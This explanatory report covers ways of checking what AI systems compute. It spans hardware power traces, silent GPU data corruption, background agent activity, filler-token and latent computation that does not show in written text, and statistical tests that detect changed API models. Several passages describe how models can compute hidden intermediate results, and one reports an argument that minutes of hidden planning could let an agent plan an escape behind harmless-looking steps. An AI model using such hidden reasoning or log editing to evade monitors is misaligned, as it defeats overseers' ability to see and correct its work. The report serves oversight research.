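The operator's electrical equipment could also remove much of the rhythm before it reaches a meter on the grid side. Jensen and colleagues built a unit with filters and a battery that spreads an 80% drop in a rack's power over tens of seconds. A data centre might install one just to protect the electricity grid, which can't adjust to such sudden changes.

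### Which model is running?

None of these monitors identifies the model or what it is computing. Rahman and Tajdari see this as an advantage, because a cloud company can check for training without access to its customers' weights or data, but it is a serious limitation for anyone who wants to know whether a model has changed. Two models with the same structure and different weights perform nearly the same sequence of matrix multiplications, so if an operator replaced a model with a version fine-tuned to behave differently, the power trace would probably look almost identical. It would be similarly hard to distinguish a harmless request from a dangerous one of the same length.

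A physical trace contains more information than the classifiers extract. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks that used physical signals to recover a network's structure and weights. Other attacks reconstructed users' text from which "experts", or specialised parts of a model, were active for each token. These attacks were targeted, and nobody has shown that a routine power monitor could do the same across a data centre.

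Even when a monitor correctly identifies a job as training, it can't show whether the job was authorised, so the inspector also needs a record of which jobs were supposed to run.

### Wrong results behind normal counters

In silent data corruption, by contrast, the internal state is wrong while the counters look normal. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 GPUs that had produced wrong results in ByteDance's training clusters. Their performance counters, status registers, clock speeds and temperature limits were indistinguishable from those of healthy GPUs. The number of memory errors detected by the hardware was also unrelated to the faults.

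This is not surprising, because a GPU that gets a multiplication wrong still runs the same instructions for about the same time. In one partial exception, a badly degraded GPU took 50 times as long as normal to multiply matrices in a high-precision number format, so timing that operation would have exposed it.

When the team repeated the work that had first revealed each fault, some GPUs failed every time, while the rarest failure occurred about once in 100 million attempts. Many faults depended on particular operations or ranges of input values. Only a quarter of the cases appeared in tests before deployment, and 40% appeared after about a year of use, so a GPU that passes its first inspection may still become unreliable later.

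*Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent measurement of how often this happens. Its system checked calculations during 35 million GPU-hours of training at ByteDance and found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs, or one per 1.9 million GPU-hours. At that rate, a cluster of 10,000 GPUs would have an incident about every eight days. Only three of the 18 incidents caused a visible failure. The true rate may be somewhat higher, because the system checked only some of the calculations. The number of incidents fell from 13 in the first half of the deployment to five in the second, as engineers removed faulty GPUs.

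In a Meta training job on about 32,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues attributed 37 of 678 unexpected interruptions, or 5.5%, to silent corruption or other numerical errors. This figure can't be compared directly with ByteDance's because it covers only problems that interrupted training. Engineers traced these interruptions to seven machines, and each investigation took between several hours and several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights out of 2 trillion had suddenly jumped by more than 10 million. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) lists silent corruption among the failures Meta encountered when training on AMD GPUs, so the problem isn't limited to NVIDIA's hardware.

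Engineers usually watch the loss, a measure of the model's error, for signs of trouble. But in the fault-injection experiments of *LLM-PRISM* (2026), some models' weights drifted substantially while the loss stayed close to normal. Even when the loss visibly jumps, the cause can be hard to identify. ByteDance engineers restarted one job ten times from the same saved state. The loss jumped in six runs, at varying points, and stayed normal in the other four. A software bug would normally have recurred at the same step, so they suspected the hardware.

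### How engineers catch silent corruption

In Zheng and colleagues' comparison, three standard offline stress tests found only between 20% and 37.5% of the defective GPUs. Their system, SDCHunter, instead repeats the exact work that led to a suspicious result. It restores a saved state and runs the same steps on two groups of GPUs, with random choices and the order of additions fixed, so healthy groups should produce identical results down to the last bit. A mismatch narrows the fault to one group, and a more detailed comparison finds the faulty GPU.

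SDCHunter identified 40 faulty GPUs, and training could usually resume within an hour. Its reported detection rate on real faults is 100%, but the comparison appears to use the same 40 GPUs that SDCHunter had found, which would guarantee a perfect score. Its 91% detection rate on faults the team deliberately inserted is a better guide. The system starts only after a problem has been noticed, so it can miss corruption that causes no symptoms.

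More detailed monitoring can make a fault produce fewer errors. When Zheng and colleagues recorded many intermediate results on two defective GPUs, error rates fell, possibly because recording changed the timing of the calculations.

Aegis, the system behind the 35-million-hour measurement, checks results while training continues. One of its methods uses a checksum based on the identity

(*AB*)**1** = *A*(*B***1**),

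where *A* and *B* are matrices and **1** is a column of ones, which adds up each row. Suppose *A* has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and *B* has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), which add up to 41 and 93. Multiplying *A* by the row sums of *B*, 11 and 15, also gives 41 and 93. If a fault turned the 50 into 54, the second row would add up to 97 and the mismatch would reveal it. For large matrices, this check takes far less work than repeating the multiplication.

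Ordinary rounding also causes small mismatches, so Aegis calculates the sums at higher precision and repeats suspicious calculations when the GPU has spare time. Training software already computes some values twice to save memory, and Aegis compares the two results. Aegis slowed training by 0.86% in total.

Aegis can give false alarms and miss faults. Its checks for unusually large mismatches produced 21 warnings. Eleven came from GPUs with reproducible faults, six came from a single GPU that offline tools could not confirm as faulty, and three came early in training, when the numbers are often unusual. Other checks later found a faulty GPU that had corrupted a part of the model Aegis did not cover.

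Small errors remain the hardest to catch. The detector in *TrainSDC* raised one false alarm in 1,628 fault-free training steps and caught 63% of inserted faults on one model and 71% on another. It caught only 41–43% of faults that affected ten values. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) found in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* that repeating the latest step after an alarm can prevent lasting damage in models with up to 1.3 billion weights.

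## Can a model or agent be working while it appears to do nothing?

Hardware readings describe a processor, which may serve a model to many users at once, so an inspector also has to look at the software to find out whether a particular model or agent is working. Three situations can look like inactivity to a user: a language model is waiting for the next message, an agent is working while nobody is talking to it, or a model is writing text that doesn't reflect what it is computing.

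### A language model between requests

A language model with no request to process computes nothing. Its weights stay in the GPU's memory, and the server may keep cached values from a conversation, but no forward pass runs until software starts one.

This follows from the design of the transformer, the type of network behind most current language models. The next-token probabilities depend on only two things:

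*p* = *f*(*W*, *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ),

where *W* stands for the weights and *x*₁ to *x*ₙ for the tokens so far. Cached values only speed up the calculation. The time since the last message doesn't appear in the formula, so a model that receives the same tokens after a second or after a week calculates the same probabilities, apart from small numerical differences. It has no internal clock that could start another pass.

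A model could be working between a user's messages if something other than a message could start a forward pass or change the weights. A timer could send the model a prompt every hour, or the operator could train the model overnight on the day's conversations. A network that updated its own values continuously would also be working between messages, but it would need a different design. Other users' requests use the same weights and keep the GPU busy, but handling them doesn't involve processing this user's conversation.

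Keeping a conversation available takes up resources even when no computation takes place. *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure* (2026), a study of agents in commercial use, measures this as context residency,

*L* = ∫ *K*(*t*) d*t*,

where *K*(*t*) is the number of tokens in a session's context at time *t*, and the integral runs from the start of the session to the end of its last request. A session with 50,000 tokens of context that waits ten minutes for a person to reply adds 30 million token-seconds without a single forward pass. In the study, 14.3% of sessions accounted for 98.5% of context residency. The same sessions produced 86.0% of the generated tokens, so most of the waiting and most of the work happened in the same places. A high figure therefore can't tell an inspector which of the two a session was doing. It also counts tokens that the server may already have dropped from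 its cache.

### Work outside the conversation

An agent includes software that can start forward passes without a new message, so a quiet chat window is weak evidence that the agent is inactive. The table lists the main kinds of background activity and the records where an inspector could find them. The inference log is the server's record of requests to the model, including the time and token count of each.

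| Activity | What starts it | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled run | A timer, such as one set for 7 a.m. every day | Scheduler's job list and history; inference log |
| Event-triggered run | A new email or a message in a work chat | Event log of the connected service; inference log |
| Background process | A command that the agent ran earlier | Operating system's process list; file and network logs |
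| Sub-agent | A request from the main agent to another model, or another copy of itself | Main agent's tool-call log; inference log for the sub-agent's own session |
| Processing of stored context | The operator's software, between user requests | Inference log; changes to the stored text |

Background processes are easy to overlook because the model does nothing while they run. An agent might start a long download and finish its turn a second later, leaving the inference log empty for hours while the download continues. An observer can also miss sub-agents' work by searching the log for the wrong session. The main agent's entries may stop while it waits for its sub-agents, each of which has its own entries.

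Processing stored context began as a way to save time and money. Lin, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Sleep-time Compute*, point out that a model is typically idle between requests, even though the software often already has the material for the next question, such as a document or a company's code. They prompted the model to analyze this context in advance, draw inferences that might be useful, and write a new version of it. When a question arrived, the model answered it from the new version instead of the original.

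On two sets of maths problems, which the team had split into background and question, preparing from the background beforehand cut the tokens needed at question time to about a fifth for the same accuracy. More preparation raised accuracy by up to 13% on one set and 18% on the other. Preparation helped most when the question was easy to predict from the background. OpenAI's o1 gained little, and two other models did slightly better without preparation when they could write at length after seeing the question.

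Operators have a financial reason to let a model prepare before questions arrive. Lin and colleagues assumed that a token costs ten times as much when a user is waiting for it, and found that preparation cut the average cost per question by a factor of up to 2.5 when ten questions concerned the same material. In an invented example where each preparation token costs one unit, ten unprepared answers of 1,000 tokens each would cost 10 × 1,000 × 10 = 100,000 units. With 20,000 tokens of preparation and 200 tokens per answer, the cost would be 20,000 + 10 × 200 × 10 = 40,000 units, and the model would write 91% of its tokens before anyone asked a question.

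This kind of processing changes the system's internal state between messages. The next answer depends on *c*′, a text that the user may never have seen. A mistake in that text could affect every later question about the same material.

### A product that acts unprompted

OpenAI's Dots are personal agents that work between conversations, each with its own cloud computer and browser. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched them for Pro subscribers in September 2026 and opened them to the Plus plan on 2 December. TechRadar's *OpenAI launches Dots, its always-on AI agents that are always watching* describes a display that lists a dot's activity as in progress, scheduled or completed.

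The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s Dots explained* reports that a dot carries out "proactive research" in the background when its user has given it no task. According to OpenAI's help pages, quoted in Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking*, the dot can then read connected sources that the user has permitted, such as a calendar, and save private notes. Its research tools can't send messages to other people, change content through plugins, or control a browser or computer. Users can adjust what a dot may do by itself, but they can't lift these restrictions.

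Although the dot's access to the user's accounts is "read-only", its notes change its stored memory and may change how it responds the next day. At launch, users couldn't view or edit individual memories, and disconnecting an app didn't erase what the dot had already saved from it. OpenAI could check its own inference log to see what a dot had done overnight, but a user would have to rely on the dot's display and messages, or on the connected services' access logs if those record reads.

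### What agents do without a task

Dots work towards goals that a user or company has set. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (Szeider, 2025) tested what agents do without such a goal. The study ran six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google three times each, for a total of 18 runs. The system prompt told each agent, "You have no external task and can do what you want." Whenever an agent finished a response, the software immediately ran it again with its full history, and its last output served as a private note for the next cycle. Each run lasted ten cycles.

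The agents could store and search notes and send messages to a human operator, who replied briefly but didn't start conversations. They could not run code or act on outside systems. The software logged their tool calls, reasoning tokens, stored notes and messages.

All the agents kept busy. Average output ranged from 44,800 characters per run for Grok 4 to 82,900 for Claude Sonnet 4. Szeider sorted the runs into three groups:

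- In seven runs, the agent set itself a project. One o3 agent designed a search algorithm based on ant colonies, wrote a program to test it, and found four bugs by working through the code without running it.
- In four runs, the agent experimented on itself. One Gemini 2.5 Pro agent predicted that its next cycle would begin with a message to the operator, but the cycle began with it rereading its notes.
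- In seven runs, the agent wrote philosophy about its own nature.

All three GPT-5 runs and all three o3 runs produced projects, while all three Claude Opus 4.1 runs produced philosophy. Only Grok 4 appeared in every group. No agent asked for more capabilities or tried to continue past the end of its session.

Szeider's study can be relevant to what an agent might do after finishing a job early, but it can't show that a model would start working by itself, because the software ran the model again after every response. The prompt also described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and told it to choose what to explore, which is close to giving it a task. The consistency between runs is less surprising given that the temperature was between 0 and 0.2 and each model had only three runs. Szeider attributes the patterns to training data rather than self-awareness, and notes that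 ten cycles may be too few to show longer-term changes.

*OpenLife* (2026) followed six agents in a longer deployment on Discord. It counted a message as spontaneous if nobody had written to the agent in the previous 15 minutes, and as a reaction otherwise. Over time, spontaneous messages came to make up most of the daily total. When the team later limited the agents' spending to $15 a day, the agents wrote less, but the spontaneous share stayed high. The team had changed the setup several times during the run, so it couldn't separate the effects of those changes from any change that arose in the agents themselves.

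The 15-minute rule is also a rough way to identify what caused a message. A reply that took 20 minutes to prepare would count as spontaneous, and a scheduled message sent just after someone else spoke would count as a reaction. A monitor that recorded the trigger for each run, such as a timer or an incoming message, would avoid both errors.

### Computation behind meaningless text

The text a model writes may contain nothing about the computation that leads to its answer. The simplest demonstration comes from experiments with filler tokens, in which researchers place a row of dots, or a count such as "1 2 3 4 5", between a question and its answer and measure whether the model answers more accurately.

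Dots can help because the model processes every token through all its layers. The position where the answer begins can use values computed at the dots, so a hundred dots provide a hundred extra places for intermediate results. They don't allow a longer chain of dependent steps, because a layer can use only what lower layers have computed at the same or earlier positions. The number of layers limits the chain, however many dots there are. Written reasoning avoids this limit because the model feeds each word it produces back through all its layers.

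*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Verdun and Marks, 2026) reports that in early experiments, Lanham and colleagues replaced models' written reasoning with dots and saw no benefit. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) then showed that small transformers could learn to use such filler, but only with training examples that split the problem into parts the model could solve in parallel. When the other training examples contained steps that depended on earlier results, filler gave no improvement on the longer problems.

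More recent models benefit without any special training. Brauer and colleagues cite work by Greenblatt in which 300 counting tokens raised the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 18% to 34% on questions that required combining three facts. They ran their own experiments on two models with downloadable weights, so they could examine the activations as well as the answers.

| Task | DeepSeek V3, without → with filler | Kimi K2, without → with filler |
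|---|---|---|
| Recall a number and add another to it | 54% → 72% | not given |
| Recall two numbers and add them | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Name a letter in a word that the model must first work out | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Solve a chain of equations | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

Dots, numbers and letters of the alphabet worked about equally well as filler. Scrambled sequences helped less, and filler placed before the question didn't help. A third large model, Qwen 3 480B, improved only slightly on the letter task and didn't improve on addition.

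The team then looked for intermediate results at the dots using the logit lens, which converts the activations at a middle layer into the token the model would produce if it stopped there. Suppose the question asks for the sum of the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, 74 and 6. In DeepSeek V3, the first number typically appeared over the first few dots, the second over later ones, and the sum just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, the two numbers were still there but the sum was missing.

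To check whether the model used the values it cached at the dots, Brauer and colleagues copied them from one question's run into another's. With 100 dots, the first question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th place among the candidates in the second run. The model gave that answer in 13% of cases, so the cached values influenced the result without fully determining it.

They could also recover the hidden values without knowing them in advance. For each question, they collected the 50 strongest candidate tokens from the activations and asked another language model to pick out the intermediate results, which it did correctly 82–94% of the time. The tasks had short, clearly separate intermediate values, and the method requires access to the activations, since the visible text was only a row of dots.

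In most of these experiments the researchers supplied the filler, but a model can also benefit from filler it writes itself. When given examples and told not to reason in words, Kimi K2.5 produced filler in 71% of attempts. On those attempts, 25 counting tokens raised its accuracy on the equations from 28.7% to 45.8%. The experiment does not show how often a model would do this without being asked.

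### Thinking of one thing while writing another

A model can also write an ordinary sentence while computing something unrelated to it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) asked several of Anthropic's Claude models to copy out a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", and to write nothing else. Lindsey only recorded the models' activations in this experiment, but inserted concepts into them in the paper's other main experiments.

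He first needed a concept vector, a list of numbers representing the word inside the model. He obtained such vectors by comparing the activations for a prompt about the concept with those for a control prompt. He then measured how closely the activations **a** at each token of the copied sentence pointed in the direction of the concept vector **v**:

similarity = (**a** · **v**) / (|**a**| |**v**|).

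A value of 1 means the same direction and 0 means no alignment. Concept vectors for other unrelated words provided the baseline.

Every model represented the word more strongly than the baseline when told to think about it. In Claude Opus 4.1, the similarity often rose sharply at particular tokens, with no obvious pattern to which ones. When the instruction was not to think about the word, the representation was weaker, but in most models it was still above the baseline. The word appears in both prompts, so its presence alone can't explain the difference in strength. Promising a reward for thinking about the word had much the same effect as a direct instruction, while a sentence such as "I often think about aquariums" had little or none.

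In older models, the word was still present in the last layer, where it could influence the next token. In newer models, including Opus 4.1, it had faded to baseline by that layer, so it had essentially no effect on the written sentence. A reader could not have told from the sentence that the model was representing aquariums.

The finding covers only representing a single word, which is much simpler than planning or solving a problem. Lindsey used few prompt formats and warns that a concept vector may carry meanings besides the intended one. He also suggests that the models may use much the same mechanism they would use to talk about the word.

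### Hard problems without written working

A better measure of how much a model can do without showing it is how hard a problem it can solve without written working. In December 2026, Taylor and colleagues at AISI reported results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on maths problems. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, Astra solved problems without written working that would take a strong competition maths student about 40 minutes. Earlier models could solve only problems that would take such a student up to about 6 minutes.

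Both figures estimate difficulty by the time a human would need. They don't mean that Astra computed silently for 40 minutes, since a short answer without reasoning needs only a few forward passes.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, an outside test from September 2026, estimated the length of task, measured in human working time, that Astra completes half the time without writing out its reasoning. The team ran Astra on 37 sets of tasks, told it to answer immediately, and confirmed that it used no hidden reasoning tokens. Their best guess was 15 to 40 minutes, with a wider uncertainty range of 8 minutes to an hour. An AISI estimate that they cite, also based on maths, was 30 minutes.

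Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the task sets, so the team had too few hard tasks to find its limit. A curve fitted to the short-answer tasks gave a horizon of 2.5 hours. The team then added ten imaginary sets of tasks lasting 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail all of them, which lowered the horizon to 18.7 minutes. The assumption is reasonable, but it reduced the estimate by a factor of eight. On the second curve, Astra would succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of up to about 1.5 minutes.

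Performance also varied widely by problem type. Astra answered 77% of competition maths questions correctly, compared with 39% for the earlier GPT-5.5. Adding 500 counting tokens as filler raised Astra's score by about 12 percentage points. It solved only 31% of sudokus and 15% of KenKen puzzles, a similar type of number grid. AISI's figure for maths therefore doesn't measure everything the model might compute without writing it down.

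Readers of the September test disagreed about what it meant for monitoring. One argued that a few minutes' worth of hidden planning would be enough for an agent to consider escaping and choose harmless-looking first steps, and that it could plan again at many points in a long task. Another replied that even an hour's worth would be too little to evade good monitors or organise an ambitious project. They disagreed partly about whether success on short questions carries over to long tasks. Astra scored well on questions about strategic scheming (92% and 85%), but these didn't require it to maintain a hidden plan over hundreds of actions.

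The question has practical importance for agents that work unattended, because OpenAI states that Dots run on GPT-6 Astra.

### What would establish that an agent is inactive?

For a bare language model, a complete inference log is enough. If it contains no request to the model between 14:00 and 15:00, the model computed nothing in that hour. An agent has more parts, and an inspector would need to observe all of the following for the same period:

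- The inference log contains no forward passes for the agent, its sub-agents or any software that processes its stored context.
- No program that the agent started is running, either on its own computer or on another machine it can use.
- The network logs contain no connections from its computer, and connected services have no record of anyone using its credentials.
- Its stored memory and context are the same at the end as at the beginning. A checksum, a short number calculated from a file's contents, would reveal almost any change.

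One clear sign of work shows that the agent was active, but a gap in any of these records does not prove that it was idle. The agent must also be unable to edit the logs, because otherwise a log could be empty because the agent deleted its entries.

The inspector should also read the list of scheduled jobs and event triggers. An agent with a job set for 7 a.m. could pass a 12-hour inspection that began at 8 a.m. because it was inactive throughout, then start work the next morning without anyone sending it a message.

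Users can rarely make all these checks. The company that runs the model usually holds the inference log, and GPU readings are little help on a shared server because other people's requests keep it busy. On a machine reserved for one agent, low GPU readings can at least put an upper limit on how much work took place there.

These checks can't rule out that a model is computing more than its text requires while it writes. An inspector can use an inference log that counts every token, including filler and hidden reasoning, to put an upper bound on the number of forward passes, but would need the activations to find out what the model computed in them.

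## How can an outsider tell that a model has changed?

Users who can't see a model's inference log or activations can still test whether the model has changed, by comparing its answers with earlier or trusted ones. They need only an API, which lets programs send text to the model and get text back.

### Comparing two sets of answers

An unchanged model can give different answers to the same prompt, so an outsider has to collect two large sets of answers and check whether both could have come from the same probability distribution. Collecting the sets from one service at two different times shows whether the service has changed. If the model's weights are published, the outsider can also compare the service's answers with those from a copy of the weights, which shows whether the provider is serving the model it advertises.

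Several kinds of change can alter the distribution:

- The provider trains the model further or replaces it with another.
- The provider quantizes the weights, which means storing them less precisely to save memory.
- Someone edits the system prompt or the sampling settings.
- Engineers move the model to other GPUs or install new kernels, which can round the same calculation differently.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) cites three incidents in 2025 in which xAI's chatbot Grok ran on the platform X with an altered system prompt. The company blamed rogue employees for two and a bad update for the third. Even a harmless weight update may stop an inspector's probes from working, because they were trained on the old weights.

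A statistical test's significance level is the false-positive rate that the tester accepts, often 5%. Its power is how often it detects a real difference of a given size.

### Model Equality Testing

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test that needs only the text of the answers. In their main experiments it worked as follows:

1. Choose 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a 100-character extract from Wikipedia.
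2. Collect an average of ten continuations per prompt from each source, at temperature 1 and up to 50 tokens long.
3. Compare continuations of the same prompt in pairs, and count the positions at which both have the same token. This count is their similarity.
4. Calculate the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which is the average similarity within the first set, plus the average similarity within the second, minus twice the average similarity between the sets.
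5. Draw both sets from the reference model many times to learn how large the MMD gets by chance. Report a difference if the observed value exceeds 95% of these.

Suppose every answer is "yes" or "no", and the first source answers "yes" 60% of the time and the second 50%. The probability of a match is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52 for two answers from the first source, 0.50 for two from the second, and 0.50 for one from each. The MMD is 0.52 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.02. It would be zero if both sources answered "yes" equally often.

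The test works on longer text because it counts matches position by position. If it counted only identical continuations, it would find almost none among 50-token answers, even from an unchanged model.

In simulations, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized models and models with a watermark, a statistical pattern that a provider hides in text to identify it later. It was much less likely to detect that weights were stored in 16 bits instead of 32. It detected fine-tuning more than half the time after one pass through 1,000 examples, even when the examples were code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. It always detected when one model had been replaced by another, except for some swaps within Meta's Llama family, where its power was about 75%.

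Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints (an endpoint is one model served by one provider) in summer 2024, covering four Llama models and nine providers. The test flagged 11 endpoints, including all of Perplexity's but none of Together AI's. Each audit cost less than $1. Liang, a coauthor, co-founded Together AI, and the team states that it shared no results with any provider before publication.

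The audit couldn't show why an endpoint differed, but some of the differences were large. On the Wikipedia prompts, the outputs of Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B differed from those of Meta's published weights about as much as the outputs of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

### Why log-probabilities need so few queries

A sampled token gives very little information about the probability behind it. Suppose a token's probability falls from 0.60 to 0.59, and the tester can only count how often it appears. For a significance level of 5% and a power of 80%, the number of samples needed in each period is

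*n* ≈ 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where 7.85 is (1.960 + 0.842)², from the normal distribution. This gives 7.85 × (0.2400 + 0.2419) / 0.01², or about 38,000 samples per period.

Some services also return the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. The tester would then see the value fall from −0.511 to −0.528, a difference *d* of 0.0168. If repeated readings vary with a standard deviation σ of 0.01, the number needed is

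*n* ≈ 7.85 × 2σ² / *d*² = 7.85 × 2 × 0.01² / 0.0168² ≈ 5.6,

or about six per period. A tester who also had to estimate σ from so few readings would need one or two more. The saving depends heavily on σ: with a standard deviation of 0.1, the tester would need about 560 readings.

The method that Chauvin and colleagues built on this idea, log-probability tracking, uses a prompt consisting of the letter "x" and requests one token of output. They repeat the request in each period and average the log-probability of every token that the service returns, typically the top 5 to 20. Their statistic is

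*S* = (1/*m*) Σ |*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ|,

where *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the averages for token *i* in the two periods and *m* is the number of tokens. To judge whether *S* is unusually large, they shuffle the responses between the two periods many times and recalculate it. The share of shuffles that give a value at least as large as the real one is the p-value, and a p-value below 5% counts as a detected change.

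The method was tested on 290 altered versions of five small open models. The alterations included fine-tuning, adding random noise and removing weights, and some were tiny. The costs below assume one test an hour for a year at OpenAI's price for GPT-4.1.

| Method | AUROC | 95% confidence interval | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | 0.864–0.958 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | 0.802–0.944 | $332 |
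| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | 0.612–0.731 | $146 |

The first two intervals overlap, so log-probability tracking's clearest advantage over the algebra questions is its lower price. The difference in sensitivity was larger for very small changes. Log-probability tracking reliably detected the removal of 0.1% of a model's weights, while the algebra questions needed about 6% to be removed and Model Equality Testing about half. All three methods had trouble detecting LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that changes the weights much less than full fine-tuning does. Model Equality Testing did worse here than in its own simulations, partly because many of these changes were much smaller.

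### Tracking real services

Chauvin and colleagues also queried 189 commercial endpoints every hour, for a total of more than four months. Testing all 189 hourly at a 5% significance level would produce about 227 false alarms a day (189 × 24 × 0.05). The team therefore reported a change only when *S* was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and large in absolute terms.

They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, 34 of them affecting models with published weights. One of the 37 was probably trivial, since the text of the returned tokens had changed but their probabilities had not. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details. Without the providers' records, nobody can tell how many of the 37 were real or how many changes the method missed.

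This method needs log-probabilities, but only 23% of the endpoints that the team could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them. A one-token test can also miss changes that appear later in an answer, such as a new setting that makes the model stop sooner. And it doesn't show whether the provider changed the model or just the hardware.

### Why identical requests give different numbers

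Log-probabilities vary even when nobody has changed anything. This variation sets a noise floor, below which a real change is hard to distinguish from chance.

Computers round after each addition, so the order of a sum can affect the result. In one example from Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab points out that the kernels in a typical forward pass don't depend on which of a GPU's parallel units finishes first, though engineers often assumed that unpredictable finishing times made the order vary. Given exactly the same set of requests, the server produces exactly the same numbers.

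A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and many kernels divide up their sums differently depending on the batch size. That size depends on how busy the service is, so other users' traffic can slightly shift one user's log-probabilities. Providers also spread requests over different GPUs, which adds to the variation.

These tiny differences can change the text. Thinking Machines Lab gave a Qwen model with 235 billion weights the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. After that, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". Once two responses differ by a word, the model is continuing from different text, so later words can differ too.

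Kernels that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size remove this source of noise. With them, all 1,000 answers were the same. They are slower, though. In a separate test on a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42, or 61.5% longer. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a slowdown of 34.35% for SGLang, a widely used program for running models. But an outsider can't install these kernels on someone else's server, and a new GPU type or software version can still change the numbers.

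Because traffic affects the readings, a tester should spread them out over time. Six readings taken in the same minute may all reflect the same level of traffic, which can make the service look more consistent than it is. Chauvin and colleagues took hourly readings and compared them in windows of 24, each covering a full day of busy and quiet periods.

### Detecting changes from text alone

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) also uses rounding noise, to build a cheap test for services that return only text. At temperature zero, most prompts always produce the same first token, and a small change to the model makes no visible difference. But if two tokens are almost exactly tied for first place, rounding noise can make the model produce either one. The team calls a prompt that produces such a tie a border input.

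The mathematics shows why border inputs are so sensitive. If *g* is the gap between the scores of two leading tokens and *T* is the temperature, the first token's probability relative to the second is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*g*/*T*)).

When *g* is 0, each token appears half the time. Suppose an update raises *g* to 0.01. At a temperature of 1, *p* rises only to 50.25%, a change that would take a huge number of samples to detect. At a temperature of 0.001, *p* rises to 99.995%, so the other token almost never appears.

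To find border inputs, the tester sends many one-token prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that produce more than one answer. The team recorded 50 answers to each of five border inputs as a baseline, then collected three answers to each in every later check. One border input would not be enough, because if two answers are equally likely, all three responses match by chance in 2 × 0.5³ = 25% of checks. If the five inputs behave independently, this happens for all of them in the same check only about once in 1,000 checks.

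The method detected changes to open models with an AUROC of 0.9. Hourly tests would cost an estimated $2.20 a year. A version of Model Equality Testing at temperature zero reached an AUROC of 0.61 for the same price. The team found border inputs on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints.

One study monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of these. On 29 January 2026, the company redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion weights to a different model with 14 billion. Two other changes may be related to another replacement in the same changelog, although they appeared at other providers.

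### When honest services differ

Comparing a service with a reference copy is also difficult because honest providers run the same model with different temperatures, repetition penalties and system prompts. A dishonest provider may send only some requests to a cheaper model, so that most answers still come from the advertised one.

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) set the threshold for Model Equality Testing high enough to tolerate these legitimate differences. With 200 requests, the test then had no power to detect a service that replaced 10% of its answers. *API-TAIL* used fewer answers per prompt than the original test, which may have weakened the test, but a version closer to the original also failed, even when the service replaced 25% of its answers.

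Their own method relies on the fact that a different temperature or system prompt tends to shift all the answers together, while a substitute model produces a few that look especially strange. The tester runs the advertised model locally and scores each answer by how surprising its tokens are:

*z* = Σ(*s*ₜ − *H*ₜ) / √(Σσₜ²).

Here *s*ₜ is the negative log-probability of token *t*, *H*ₜ is its expected value if the model had written the token, and σₜ² is the variance around that value. The tester adjusts one temperature setting until the scores average close to zero, which removes most of the shift common to all answers. The tester then counts the answers that still score above 3. For long answers from one Qwen model, the test raised an alarm when more than five out of 200 scored above 3.

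The method's false-positive rate never exceeded 6.9% on 26 ordinary honest endpoints. When 10% of answers came from a substitute model, it detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It had the most trouble with the previous release of the same model, which in one setting it detected at most 7% of the time, even when a quarter of the answers came from that release. It also flagged one provider, which openly adds its own system prompt, in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% of audits with long ones.

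This approach works only for models with published weights. For closed models, a tester can compare a reseller with the developer's own service. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) prompted models to choose from short lists of options, such as letters, numbers or colours. Models differ in which options they choose most often, so the pattern of choices can identify a model. The test used five prompts, sent 50 times each, and cost between $0.003 and $0.048 for the four models whose costs the team calculated. For those models, it was correct more than 99.5% of the time when a reseller served either the advertised model or a complete substitute.

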